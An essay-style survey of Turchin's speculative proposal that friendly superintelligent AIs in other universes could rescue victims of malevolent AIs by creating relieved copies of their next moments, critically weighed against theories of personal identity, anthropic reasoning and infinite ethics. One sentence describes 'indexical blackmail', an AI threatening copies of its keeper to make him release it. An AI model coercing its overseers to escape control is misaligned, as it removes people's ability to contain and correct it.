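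Human behaviour suggests that an AI with typical human values might care only a little about beings in other universes. Most people in rich countries would save a child from a nearby pond, but they give fairly little to charity and usually prefer local causes. An AI that simply carries out its users' instructions would do nothing for other universes unless somebody asked it to. Even slight concern could matter if there were enough distant beings. If an AI gave each one a millionth of the weight of a nearby being, and there were a trillion times as many of them, the distant beings would count for a million times more in total. But the AI's makers might reasonably limit how far such calculations could override the interests of the people it was built to serve.

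Whether friendly AIs would take part therefore depends partly on their developers. Oesterheld considers the need for future superintelligent AIs to reason correctly about decision theory one of the most important practical consequences of his argument. Treutlein warns that promoting this kind of cooperation could worsen other risks from advanced AI. Research on the subject continues on a small scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists work as recent as 2025, but describes the topic as "not currently one of our research priorities".

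## The proposal to rescue sufferers by creating copies of their next moments

Even if friendly AIs in many universes agreed to help the victims of malevolent AIs, they could not send anything to them. In *Back to the Future*, Turchin argues that they could still help by creating copies of a victim's next moment in which the pain has stopped. If there are a thousand of these copies, and each is as truly the victim's next moment as the one the malevolent AI produces, the victim will almost certainly find that the pain has ended.

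Turchin expects a superintelligent AI to find better methods. His procedure would also apply to past suffering. He begins with his memory of a fire in which a girl burned to death behind barred windows, and extends the idea to animals as far back as the dinosaurs.

### What the proposal assumes

Five premises carry most of the argument:

- Everything possible exists, including enough friendly AIs to share the work of rescue.
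- Superintelligence is possible. Without it, nobody could torture digital minds for ever, and nobody could create enough copies to save them.
- Memory and similarity make someone the same person from one moment to the next, with no need for physical continuity. An observer-moment is one brief conscious state of one observer. If observer-moment B includes the memory of having just been in observer-moment A, then B is a next moment of A, whatever brain or computer produces it. One moment can therefore have many next moments.
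- Measure depends on the number of copies. Measure is the weight an observer-moment has when one asks how likely one is to find oneself in it.
- Malevolent AIs are rare, and the friendly AIs all know it. Each friendly AI can then count on the others to have far more resources in total than the malevolent ones.

Turchin also needs the self-sampling assumption, which turns numbers of copies into probabilities.

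Counting copies is a simplification. If the copies are in different quantum branches, each one counts in proportion to the weight of its branch. A thousand relieved copies in a branch with a thousandth of the weight of the victim's own would together count as much as the one suffering continuation, so the victim's chance of relief would be only one half. Turchin also considers that a mind running on more energy might have more measure, in which case an AI could use more energy instead of making more copies. He leaves it to the superintelligent AI to work out what measure depends on.

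Turchin argues that even if everything possible exists, and every victim already has relieved next moments somewhere, creating more would help because the existing ones have very little measure. The friendly AIs would make them common. Without the AIs, there is still a universe for every cancer patient where a doctor announces a cure in the next moment, but such universes are so rare that no patient can expect to find herself in one.

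According to Turchin, people who fear that an AI will torture them forever already accept most of these premises. If a person could survive only through physical continuity, no AI could bring back the dead to torture them, and death would be a reliable escape. A malevolent AI can resurrect its victims only if a copy is the same person, and in that case a friendly AI can resurrect them too.

This answers the fear of being resurrected for torture, but most suffering risks don't involve bringing anyone back. A digital worker that an AI creates and keeps in pain suffers regardless of which theory of identity is right. If identity turned out to depend on physical continuity, Turchin's method could not rescue the worker.

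### Not knowing where one is

The proposal relies on indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about one's own place in a world rather than about what the world contains. Turchin imagines 100 copies of a person in 100 boxes that look the same from inside. Ninety-nine boxes are red on the outside and one is green. Each copy knows this but can't see the color of his own box. By the self-sampling assumption, he should be 99% confident that his box is red.

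Turchin's boxes closely resemble the Dungeon, an earlier example from Bostrom's chapter *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*. A hundred prisoners are in separate cells, 90 of them blue on the outside and 10 red, and Bostrom holds that each prisoner should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell. One of his arguments is about betting. If all the prisoners thought the two colours equally likely, each would accept an even bet of $1 that his cell was red, and a bookmaker who offered everyone this bet would win $90 and lose $10. If the prisoners must all assign the same probability to being in a blue cell, only 90% protects them from a certain loss as a group.

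This reasoning works even if nobody assigned the prisoners to their cells at random. They could have been there since birth, so long as they know nothing that hints at the colour. It also works for people who live at different times. In an example that Bostrom takes from the philosopher John Leslie, three people receive an emerald in one century and 5,000 receive one several centuries later. Someone who has an emerald but doesn't know the date should bet on the later century. Turchin's proposal needs this extension to different times, because a friendly AI might create the copies of sufferers' next moments billions of years after the suffering itself.

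Indexical blackmail, in which an AI threatens copies of its keeper to make him let it out, exploits the same uncertainty. The blogger Scott Alexander turned this threat into a rescue in *The Hour I First Believed*, a half-serious speculation about God posted on Slate Star Codex on April Fools' Day 2018. He imagined that superintelligent AIs across the multiverse would merge their values by acausal bargaining, and that the resulting agent would care about mortals in universes it couldn't reach. To help one of them, it would simulate a thousand copies of that person and then change the simulation for the better, which Alexander called "simulation capture". He suggested that identical copies might share a single stream of consciousness, so that most of the person would already be in the simulation when the copies began to differ from the original.

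Alexander thought this would work best at the moment of death, when nothing of the person would remain behind. But a malevolent AI keeps its victims alive, so the torture still goes on in one continuation, however many continuations without torture a friendly AI creates.

### The salvation algorithm

Turchin calls his procedure the salvation algorithm. Let S be a sufferer and S(t) her observer-moment at time t. Her next moment could be S(t+1), in which she is still in agony, or S′(t+1), in which she remembers S(t) but the agony has stopped or greatly eased.

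1. S(t) is suffering in a malevolent AI's simulation, in a universe that no friendly AI can affect.
2. A friendly AI in another universe creates 1,000 copies of S′(t+1).
3. At time t, S can't tell which of her next moments she will find herself in. There are 1,001 of them and 1,000 are relieved.
4. The friendly AI continues each copy with a moment S′(t+2), in which any remaining pain declines quickly but not all at once. A sudden change might break the chain of similar moments that makes her the same person. Her memories of the pain may also need treatment, since they could be traumatic in themselves.
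5. Each copy then has its own life, which becomes happier and happier.
6. The friendly AI merges some of these lives to save computation.
7. The malevolent AI creates S(t+1), in which the torture continues.
8. The friendly AI repeats the procedure for S(t+1), and for every later moment of suffering.

These steps are in logical rather than chronological order, since universes without contact share no common time. The friendly AI doesn't have to act in the instant after S(t), as long as the mind it creates remembers S(t) as the moment just before.

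The chance that S finds herself relieved is

1000 / (1000 + 1) = 1000/1001 ≈ 0.999,

or 99.9%, which Turchin misprints as "0.999%". If she is unlucky, she gets the same chance again at the next moment. The probability that she is still in the malevolent AI's simulation after two steps is (1/1001)<sup>2</sup>, or about one in a million.

The friendly AI could also make do with far fewer copies. If it creates only one relieved continuation at each step, S has an even chance of escape each time. The probability that she is still suffering after ten steps is then

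(1/2)<sup>10</sup> = 1/1024.

This calculation assumes that S's measure divides afresh at every step, with half of what is left going to the new copy. One could instead simply count the copies after ten steps. If each rescued copy lives on as one person, there are ten relieved versions of S and one in agony, so a random choice among them would pick the one in agony with probability 1/11. Turchin's premise that measure depends on the number of copies doesn't determine which calculation is right. With 1,000 copies per step the results differ even more, since dividing the measure gives about one in 10<sup>30</sup> after ten steps and counting gives one in 10,001. S has good odds either way, but the version with one copy per step looks much less effective if one simply counts.

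### Why Turchin changed the first version

The first version of the proposal, in *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, was to copy the moment of suffering itself. The friendly AI would create 1,000 copies of S(t) and then relieve them. S could reason like the people in the boxes. Only one of the 1,001 identical moments of agony would be in the malevolent AI's power, so she could conclude that she was probably somewhere safe and about to feel better.

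Turchin admitted that this would multiply the total suffering by 1,000, but argued that very short pain should count for less, because anyone can bear a tenth of a second of it. One reader answered that a tenth of a second of pain is a tenth as bad as a second of it. On that view, the friendly AI would inflict 100 seconds of agony to rescue S from each tenth of a second. The reader added that brief pain may be easier to bear when we know it will soon end, but an exact copy of S(t) can't know that, because it must expect what S expects, which may be endless torture.

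Two other readers were blunter. One suggested that a method of preventing s-risks has probably gone badly wrong if it involves simulating huge numbers of people in intense pain. The other couldn't see how friendly AIs that picked their copies by chance would differ from AIs that tortured people at random. Turchin later accepted that critics were right to reject this version. He noted that even if no malevolent AI existed anywhere, the friendly AIs would have created all the victims they imagined it having, just to save them.

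Turchin first offered the revised version in reply to the reader who objected to discounting short pain. It starts from the relieved moment S′(t+1). In his example, a patient is dying of cancer at midnight, and one second later a friendly AI creates 1,000 copies of her who remember dying and learn that they are cured. The AI doesn't have to create another copy of the dying patient, and the new moments are happy. Turchin thinks that relief from such agony might be among the happiest experiences possible.

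The revision also changes what S has to be uncertain about. In the boxes, each copy already exists and wonders where he is. In the revised algorithm, there is only one S(t) for the friendly AI to help, and she is in the malevolent AI's simulation but doesn't know where she will be next. Turchin holds that the same reasoning applies to future copies, so a person should expect each possible next moment in proportion to its share of the total. This requires a stronger claim about personal identity than the boxes or the Dungeon do, and whether the rescue helps anyone depends on whether that claim is true.

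Another version of the proposal acts before the pain begins. If S(t−1) is the sufferer's last moment before the torture, a friendly AI could create many pleasant continuations of S(t−1), so that she would be unlikely to experience S(t), the first moment of torture. This could keep people from entering a simulated hell, but it does little for someone who has been there for years, because her previous moments were also agony.

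### Finding victims whom nobody can observe

To create S′(t+1), a friendly AI has to produce a mind with S's memories, but it can't observe S or even learn that she exists. Turchin proposes generating possible minds at random. If memory and similarity are all that make someone the same person, then a mind that has S's memories by chance continues her life just as well as one copied from her brain.

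He takes the idea from a thought experiment that Paul Almond published in 2006. A technician loses the file containing a dead person's brain scan and replaces it with a string of ones and zeros from a quantum random generator. Under the many-worlds interpretation, every possible string appears in some branch, so in at least one branch the new file matches the lost one and the person lives again.

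In almost every other branch, the result is not the right person and usually not a mind at all. In *You Only Live Twice*, Turchin supposes that a mind takes 10<sup>15</sup> bytes to describe and puts the chance of an exact match at one in 2 to the power 10<sup>15</sup>. That counts each byte as one bit, but a byte has eight, so the number of possible files has about 2.4 quadrillion digits. Damaged versions of a person would also greatly outnumber the correct one, and some might suffer because of the damage.

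Turchin narrows the search by starting from a general model of the human mind and letting chance set only the details. In his example, a generator that picks characters at random produces "John Smith" fewer than once in 10<sup>30</sup> tries, and its typical result is gibberish. A generator that picks from ordinary human names produces it about once in 10<sup>10</sup> tries. Known facts reduce the possibilities further. If Bob remembers his dead friend as John S. and knows that the surname was either Smith or Simpson, he can toss a quantum coin to decide which one to create.

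Half the time, Bob creates the wrong man. But in another universe, an otherwise identical Bob has lost John Simpson instead of John Smith, and he tosses the same kind of coin. If each dead friend has a measure of 1, each Bob recreates Smith with a measure of 0.5 and Simpson with a measure of 0.5, so each man's total measure across the two universes is 1. Neither Bob can be sure of recreating his own friend, but each contributes to the rescue of both men by creating one of them and treating him well.

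Friendly AIs could divide the rescue of S and everyone like her in the same way. Each would pick possible minds at random, create next moments for them in which their suffering is relieved, and rely on the others to pick the rest. Turchin says that enough attempts would complete all, or almost all, of the work.

The arithmetic behind this is short. Suppose there are N tasks, one for each possible mind that needs rescuing, and the friendly AIs together make kN independent random draws. Any one draw misses a given task with probability 1 − 1/N, so the probability that all of them miss it is

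(1 − 1/N)<sup>kN</sup> ≈ e<sup>−k</sup>.

| Average draws per task (k) | Share of tasks that nobody does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.005% |
| 20 | 0.0000002% |

The AIs can thus cover nearly all the tasks without contact, though they will do many of them several times. This repetition is useful because the original algorithm calls for 1,000 copies of each relieved moment. If the AIs made an average of 1,000 draws per task, nearly every victim would get between 900 and 1,100 copies.

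But even if only a tiny share of minds is neglected, their number can still be huge. If the unknown part of a mind amounts to gigabytes of data, Turchin estimates that covering the possibilities would take about 10 to the power 10<sup>9</sup> random generators, a number with a billion digits. If there are that many tasks, 20 draws per task would leave only about two in a billion undone, but the number of neglected minds would still have nearly a billion digits. Bringing the expected number of neglected minds below one would take about 2.3 billion draws per task.

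Turchin thinks that quantum branching would remove these gaps. If a quantum generator chooses among N equally likely minds, each mind appears in exactly 1/N of the branches, so none is missed by chance. The figures in the table apply to separate random draws, such as those made by AIs in distant regions of an ordinary infinite space.

No single AI could make a noticeable difference to the total. If, for illustration, an AI controlled 10<sup>22</sup> stars and each star could support 10<sup>25</sup> minds, it could run 10<sup>47</sup> minds at once. Dividing Turchin's number of generators, 10<sup>1,000,000,000</sup>, by 10<sup>47</sup> still leaves 10<sup>999,999,953</sup>. The plan therefore needs a multiverse with a vast number of friendly AIs, which is why Turchin assumes that everything possible exists.

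### Cutting the cost

Sharing the work doesn't reduce the total, and the basic algorithm requires 1,000 full lives for every moment of suffering. Turchin suggests several ways to reduce the work. The friendly AIs could ignore bearable pain, such as a night of toothache or the pain of childbirth. He defines unbearable pain as a combination of intensity, duration and expected endlessness that would make suicide a rational choice. Even unbearable pain might be tolerable for a couple of seconds, so the AIs could rescue a victim at intervals instead of at every moment. They could also create fewer copies each time.

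Suppose an observer-moment lasts a tenth of a second. An hour of agony then contains 36,000 of them, and creating 1,000 lives for each would take 36 million lives. With one rescue every two seconds and one copy per rescue, the total falls to 1,800. By Turchin's calculation, S would still have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of remaining in the malevolent AI's simulation after 20 seconds. But this 20,000-fold reduction removes only four or five digits from a number that is a billion digits long. Restricting the range of minds that need rescuing would reduce that number far more than creating fewer copies of each mind.

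Once the rescued copies were safe, the friendly AIs could also merge them into one mind. This resembles a puzzle about anthropic reasoning that Yudkowsky described. Someone buys a lottery ticket and arranges for a computer to briefly run a great many copies of him if the ticket wins, then merge them again. If the number of copies determines what he should expect to experience, he can expect to win, even though the ticket will almost certainly lose. Turchin accepts that his proposal needs this sort of "anthropic magic" to work.

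When a reader of *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty* asked about possible problems, Turchin raised the danger that friendly AIs would fill the universe with simulations meant to rescue every ant that ever lived. He suggested that each AI could limit the resources it spends on past suffering, or use a random generator to decide whether to take part. Either would leave room for other good uses of the universe, but the participating AIs would have to make more copies for these to outnumber the suffering moments by as much as before.

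### Why rescue and resurrection become one procedure

A method that creates the next moment of every possible sufferer would also bring back the dead. Turchin reasons that anyone now in agony will die a moment later in some branches of the multiverse and survive in others. If everything possible exists, then for any person there is also a universe where an AI tortures them. So all possible people need rescuing at every moment of their lives, including the moment of death.

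Friendly AIs could use one technology for both rescue and resurrection, and wouldn't have to reconcile two sets of revived people afterwards. Rescue does seem to require more copies. A dying person soon has few continuations left, so one new copy may be enough, whereas a torture victim goes on suffering, so the relieved copies have to outnumber the suffering ones. But Turchin points out that making one copy every second would soon give the rescued versions most of the measure, because the suffering share would halve each time, falling to 1 in 1,024 after ten steps.

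Turchin had already described how an AI might resurrect the dead by simulating the past. It would collect everything that survives from human history, including archives, photographs and DNA from graves, and run a simulation consistent with those records, so the simulated Homer would have to write the *Iliad*. Whenever a simulated person died, the AI would save the person's mind state and move it to a second simulation, an afterlife that at first matched the person's religious expectations. Turchin estimates that this would take no more than one solar system's resources.

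Simulating everyone together is better than reconstructing people one at a time because a single fact, such as the existence of a tower in a town, is evidence about everyone who lived there. The AI would fill gaps in the records at random and trust AIs in other universes to fill them differently. It would randomize events in a person's life rather than the finished mind directly. A reader had objected that random minds would mostly have skills they had never practised and memories that contradicted one another. If the AI instead picks John's surname at random when he is born, the rest of his simulated life will fit that name.

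The simulation would repeat the suffering of history unless the AI prevented it. Turchin proposes that the AI switch off a person's experience whenever pain passes a high threshold, and estimate what the pain would have done to the person's mind. He accepts a trade-off, since a more exact copy may require living through more of the original pain. The salvation algorithm faces the same difficulty, because a relieved moment S′(t+1) has to contain an accurate memory of the agony at S(t). The revised version therefore avoids creating new agony only if an AI can produce that memory without simulating the experience behind it.

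Some people would not want to be brought back. Turchin suggests that AIs could leave them out, but he also sees a reason not to take a refusal literally. If friendly AIs respect refusals and malevolent ones don't, a person who refuses for fear of torture makes it more likely that any future copy of her is controlled by a malevolent AI. Others would rather create new, happy people. Turchin answers that society cares for the terminally ill even though having more children would cost less. He adds that anyone brought back alone would miss her parents and friends, who would miss theirs, so the obligation to bring people back would eventually cover everyone who had ever lived.

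Turchin also sketches an alternative that relies on time travel. A self-replicating nanorobot would go through a wormhole into the past, and its descendants would hide in people's brains and switch off any pain that became unbearable.

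## Whether creating copies would relieve anyone's suffering

The salvation algorithm adds moments of relief to the multiverse without removing any suffering, because the malevolent AI still acts as before. Whether the victim benefits depends on what connects her to the copies.

### Counting the suffering

Suppose a malevolent AI tortures someone for ten observer-moments, and 1,000 copies are created for each moment. Under the revised version of Turchin's proposal, there are still ten moments of agony. The original version copied the agony before relieving it, which raises the total to 10,010.

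The table compares the two versions using invented values. Each moment of agony is worth −100, and each copy then lives for 100 happy moments worth 1 each. In the last column, the friendly AIs ignore the victim and create 10,000 happy strangers who live equally long.

| | No rescue | Revised version | Original version | Happy strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moments of agony | 10 | 10 | 10,010 | 10 |
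| Total value | −1,000 | 999,000 | −1,000 | 999,000 |
| Average value per moment | −100 | about 1 | about 0 | about 1 |
| Value if only suffering counts | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,001,000 | −1,000 |
| Victim's chance of relief at the next moment, on Turchin's premises | 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0 |

Someone who wants the greatest total value should welcome the revised version, but should be just as pleased with the strangers. The original version gives the same total as doing nothing, but only because each copy's happy life exactly balances its moment of agony. If the copies lived happily for ever, as Turchin hopes, the total would favour the original version too, despite a thousandfold increase in agony. Someone who only wants to minimise suffering would find the original version appalling and would think the revised version achieved nothing. Both versions raise average value, but the strangers raise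 it just as well.

A reader of *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty* called its plan "an algorithmic trick without ethical value". The reader argued that the victim has still suffered, and that good lives elsewhere might outweigh this whether or not they resemble hers. Turchin replied that the plan is a trick only if identity depends on one particular brain. The reader answered that identity does not affect total or average welfare.

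Turchin then argued that the plan would raise total welfare after all, because escaping agony would feel so wonderful. But if believing that one has just escaped makes a life the best possible, an AI could give that belief to people who had never been in danger. The reader made this point too, and concluded that a link to a real sufferer was irrelevant and inefficient.

Only the last row of the table distinguishes the victim from a stranger. Another reader, who cared about observer-moments and not about which individual had them, urged Turchin to spell out an ethical theory that would make identity matter and to list it among his assumptions. One such theory would judge an action by what each person can expect from her present position. Without a rescue, the victim can expect all ten moments of agony. With the revised version, the number she can expect, including the one she is in, is about

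1 + 1/1001 + (1/1001)<sup>2</sup> + … ≈ 1.001.

Unlike a drug that works 99.9% of the time, which usually leaves nobody in pain, this treatment guarantees that someone will live through the tenth moment and remember the other nine. By Turchin's reckoning, the victim had only about one chance in 10<sup>27</sup> of becoming that person, so a theory based on prospects has to treat her agony as almost negligible, although everyone knew in advance that it would happen.

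### Which copies are the victim

On one view of personal identity, a person continues only as long as the same living body or brain does, so a copy in another universe is someone else, however similar. One of Turchin's readers took this view, writing that if he were in agony, it would not comfort him to know that people who had once been just like him were now very happy. Turchin accepts that the view is reasonable, though his method would rescue nobody if it were correct.

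The philosopher Derek Parfit gave more weight to psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that link a person's earlier and later life. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined surgeons dividing a person's brain and putting each half into a different body. Both patients wake with the original person's memories and character. They can't both be identical to the original person, since they are two people. Yet it would be odd to call the operation as bad as death, since it would have counted as a success if only one half had survived. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, not identity.

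This helps Turchin, because it allows one person to have many continuations that all contain what matters. But in Parfit's account, remembering an experience also requires a causal link to it. The rescued copies have no such link, because their memories come from a random generator in a universe that nothing from the victim's world can reach. If a novelist invents a diary that happens to match a real one on another planet word for word, she hasn't copied it. Turchin drops the causal requirement and requires only that the memories match.

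Other philosophers deny that any self lasts from one moment to the next. If they are right, nobody moves from the malevolent AI's simulation to the friendly AI's. The first simulation contains moments of agony, and the second contains moments of relief, some of which include memories of agony.

| What makes a later mind the same person | Could a malevolent AI's scanned copy of a prisoner be that prisoner? | Could a randomly generated copy in another universe be the victim? |
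|---|---|---|
| The same living body or brain | No | No |
| Psychological continuity with a causal link | Yes | No |
| Matching memories alone | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing, since no self lasts | No | No |

Turchin claims that anyone who fears eternal torture has already accepted most of the premises of rescue. This claim rests on his view that s-risks are a problem only if memory is the basis of identity. He argues that if identity depended on physical continuity instead, death would be an escape. If no self lasts, "it is not me who will suffer". If everyone is the same person, a view known as open individualism, enough happy moments will dilute the unhappy ones.

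None of this would reassure someone who worries about other people, since a trillion moments of agony are just as bad whoever has them.

The second row of the table is a more serious problem for Turchin's argument. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers 2014) describes two ways of moving a mind from a brain to a computer, which are gradually replacing parts of the brain and scanning the brain and loading the result. Both start from the person's own brain, so both preserve a causal link. A malevolent AI could therefore upload a prisoner and torture her indefinitely. Someone who agreed with Parfit would say that she had what matters in survival throughout, but would deny that a chance duplicate in another universe was a continuation of her. On this view, eternal torture would be possible but rescue would not. Turchin's premises for eternal torture match his premises for rescue only if the malevolent AI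 also has to recreate its victims by chance.

Turchin also argues that either a copy is as good as the original or people have immaterial souls. If there are souls, he suggests, God probably exists too, and a benevolent God could stop s-risks. This leaves out the possibility that a person is a living body or a causal chain, neither of which involves a soul. It is also hard to rely on God to stop s-risks if he permitted the fire that led Turchin to think about past suffering.

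### Choosing a policy instead of guessing one's location

Even if memory is enough for identity, the victim's 99.9% chance of relief comes from treating her next moment as a random draw, as the self-sampling assumption recommends. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, argues that in cases with copies we should ask which policy would have the best results, given that all the copies will follow it, instead of asking where someone probably is.

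His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Philosophers disagree about how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed tails. The self-sampling assumption gives one half, while a rival rule, under which she reasons as if she were drawn from all possible observers, gives two thirds.

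Armstrong supposes that each time Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. At a price of £x, she loses x once if it landed heads and gains 1 − x twice if it landed tails. If she adds up the results of all her wakings, the policy of buying is worth, on average,

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x = 1 − 3x/2,

so she should pay up to about 67p. If she averages over her wakings in each case, it is worth

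½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x,

and she should pay no more than 50p. Both calculations use the same fair coin and neither needs a probability for where she is. The prices differ because she values the results for her other selves in different ways. A selfish Beauty must also decide which other selves count as her. Armstrong thinks the useful concept of identity follows from what an agent cares about, not the other way round.

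In Turchin's proposal, it is the friendly AI that has a policy to choose, and it knows that the ten moments of agony will happen whatever it does. If it wants the greatest total welfare, relieved copies are worth as much to it as equally happy strangers, and if it only wants less suffering, they are worth nothing. It has a reason to make the copies resemble the victim only if it judges her situation by all her continuations together. It might, for instance, average over the next moments of each person. Using the same invented values, creating the copies would raise the victim's average from −100 to

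(1,000 × 1 − 100) / 1,001 ≈ 0.9.

One of Turchin's readers had guessed that the plan relied on something like this, a kind of average utilitarianism in which identity matters, and found it a strange moral theory. It is strange, because the victim's score can improve so much while the continuation in agony feels exactly what she would have felt without the copies.

Turchin accepts that a decision theory like Armstrong's might not support his proposal. He answers that someone in agony has few choices, wants above all for her own pain to stop, and lacks the mental energy to be a universal altruist. He thinks that if she is unsure which philosophical theory is right, she could still estimate a 10–50% chance that the rescue would work, which is better than the odds for many cancer therapies.

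But the friendly AI, which isn't in pain, would make the decision, not the victim. The comparison with medicine is also misleading. A treatment with a 30% success rate cures about 30 patients in every 100. If there is a 30% chance that Turchin is right about identity, his method has a 30% chance of working for all the victims and a 70% chance of working for none. He gives no calculation for the range of 10–50%. Most victims also wouldn't know about the plan, so they couldn't take comfort from it.

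### Whether two identical brains have two experiences

Turchin's numbers also depend on a thousand identical moments of relief counting for more than one. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, considers two brains in exactly the same conscious state and asks whether there are two experiences, which he calls Duplication, or one, which he calls Unification. This question is separate from personal identity, because one person might have two identical experiences at once.

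Bostrom argues for Duplication. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification were true, the copy would add no pain, so suffering would be no reason to object. In an infinite universe, where every possible state of a human brain already occurs somewhere, Unification would also mean that nothing we did could cause a new pain or pleasure. It also has the strange implication that a brain might start to produce experience at 10:32 tonight because it had entered a state found nowhere else, and stop at 10:34 because it had entered one that already existed in a distant galaxy.

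Unification would also make it hard to learn from observation. Astronomers measure the temperature of the faint radiation left over from the early universe at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, faulty instruments somewhere will read 3.1 degrees. We can still trust our reading, because if the true figure is 2.7, accurate readings vastly outnumber faulty ones. If all identical experiences counted as one, that difference in numbers would disappear.

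Bostrom found only one published defence of Unification, by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same sensory signals. A surgeon swaps small matching parts between them until all the material has changed places. If you were one of the brains, you would end up on the other side without having moved at any point, so Zuboff concludes that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there were two identical streams of experience throughout, whatever one says about which person had which.

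The proposed relief counts only if Duplication is true. Under Unification, 1,000 identical moments of relief would be a single experience, so the victim would have two possible next experiences, one of relief and one of agony, with no reason to think relief much more likely. Friendly AIs might avoid this problem by making every copy slightly different. But Duplication also makes the original version so cruel, because every copied moment of agony adds more pain. Turchin considered treating exact copies as a single moral object, but admitted he was still uneasy.

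Bostrom's argument also makes copies harder to count. He imagines splitting every wire lengthwise in a computer that produces experience. An imaginary line along each wire changes nothing, but inserting insulation creates two circuits that could work independently. On this account, thicker wires alone would not produce more experience, which counts against Turchin's suggestion that an AI might increase a mind's measure by running it on more energy.

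The number of experiences might not be a whole number. Suppose chance affects what the computer's parts do, and on one run they all happen to work correctly. If each part was 99.99% reliable, the run presumably produced an experience, but if the parts were purely random, the run only looked like a computation by coincidence. Bostrom thinks it implausible that experience vanishes at some exact level of reliability in between, so he suggests that some runs might produce, for example, 0.85 of an experience. This would feel the same as a full experience, but there would be less of it, in the sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two do.

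### The anthropic trilemma

If more copies do mean more experience, people could apparently choose their own luck, as in the lottery puzzle that Turchin compares to his proposal. In Yudkowsky's *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009), where the puzzle comes from, the ticket has a one in a billion chance of winning a quantum lottery, and the computer runs a trillion copies of the winner for ten seconds before merging them. The branch where the ticket wins has a billionth of the total measure, but for ten seconds it contains a trillion copies. The winners therefore outweigh the losers by

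10<sup>12</sup> × 10<sup>−9</sup> = 1,000 to 1,

and the person should be 99.9% sure of seeing a winning ticket. Turchin's victim has exactly the same odds, for the same reason.

Yudkowsky considers five ways to respond and is satisfied with none of them. One is to accept the result and agree that a little computing power gives people a kind of psychic power over which future they will experience. Turchin admits that his proposal needs this answer.

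Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that the person should expect to have won after five seconds, but expect to have lost after fifteen, when the copies have merged. This violates the ordinary rules of probability, because anyone who has won after five seconds is almost certain to still have won ten seconds later. It would also undermine Turchin's plan to save computing power by merging the rescued copies. If 1,000 of them became one, the victim would again have one relieved continuation and one in agony.

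A third response is to deny that anyone has a personal future. On this view, Yudkowsky would have no more reason to expect to be himself in five seconds than to be Britney Spears. He finds this hard to believe, since it seems to imply that a selfish person could jump off a cliff without fear because somebody else would hit the ground.

One can also deny that extra copies add any weight, a view Bostrom calls Unification. Bostrom raises difficulties for this view, and it also might not remove the psychic power, because the trillion copies could each look at a slightly different scene, forget the difference, and then merge.

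The last possibility is that minds follow a rule like the one in quantum mechanics, where a branch splits into new branches that divide the original branch's measure. The lottery trick would then fail because the trillion copies would share a billionth of the measure. A friendly AI that made 1,000 relieved copies would also achieve no more than one that made a single copy. But nobody knows how to write such a rule for computers, where an owner can buy more processors.

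The order of copying might also matter. A commenter on *The I-Less Eye* considered a hundred people called Joe, one original and the rest copies. After the first copy is made, Joe has an even chance of being the original, and copying the copy doesn't change that. By this reasoning, a friendly AI that created one relieved mind and then copied it 999 times would give the victim only a 50% chance of relief, even though the order wouldn't change the final number of copies.

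A commenter on Yudkowsky's post raised a case close to Turchin's, asking whether a person who expects to be tortured in an hour should spend that hour making copies who won't be tortured. The commenter had spent years trying to make sense of such probabilities, and had decided that agents who can copy and merge themselves should not use them to make decisions. Twelve years later, the commenter knew of no significant progress.

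### Adding copies to an infinite multiverse

In Turchin's multiverse, where everything possible exists, infinitely many copies of the victim are already in agony and infinitely many have found relief. Creating 1,000 more copies would not increase either infinite number.

The proportion of relieved copies is also hard to define, because with infinitely many copies it depends on the order in which we list them. Suppose we alternate one copy in agony with one relieved copy forever. Half seem to be relieved. If we instead list the same copies with 1,000 relieved ones after each one in agony, we never run out of either kind, and 99.9% seem to be relieved, although nobody's situation has changed. The claim that relieved copies outnumber those in agony is therefore meaningless until someone specifies a measure.

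In an infinite space, one could count the copies inside a sphere and see what limit their proportions approach as the sphere grows. Quantum mechanics gives each branch a weight. But universes that share no space or physics have no such sphere and no agreed weights. Armstrong points out that the self-sampling assumption breaks down with infinitely many observers, so Turchin relies on a rule that fails in the kind of multiverse he assumes. Armstrong's own theory still works there if the agents have finitely many options or a limit to how much they can value any outcome, but it doesn't give the victim a probability of relief.

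Infinity is also a problem for ethics. Bostrom explains in *Infinite ethics* that an infinite world probably contains infinite amounts of both good and bad, so no finite good deed changes the total. Attempts to fix theories that add up value have had serious side effects. Wilkinson concludes in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* that standard theories of this kind can't compare any of the outcomes that real people have to choose between.

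One remedy is to add up only the differences that an action makes. A friendly AI that creates 1,000 relieved copies, each with a life worth 100, would then improve the world by 100,000, however much value exists elsewhere. Tarsney and Wilkinson argue in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that many ways of extending the usual theories let us reason as if only the part we can affect existed. The first table's verdicts on total value and suffering then apply again, and creating happy strangers is still worth as much as creating relieved copies.

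According to *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), someone who cares about average value in an infinite world should count a new life as an improvement only if it is better than the average life in the background population. If the rest of the multiverse were happier on average than the rescued copies, creating them would make things worse by this standard, even though they would be glad to be alive.

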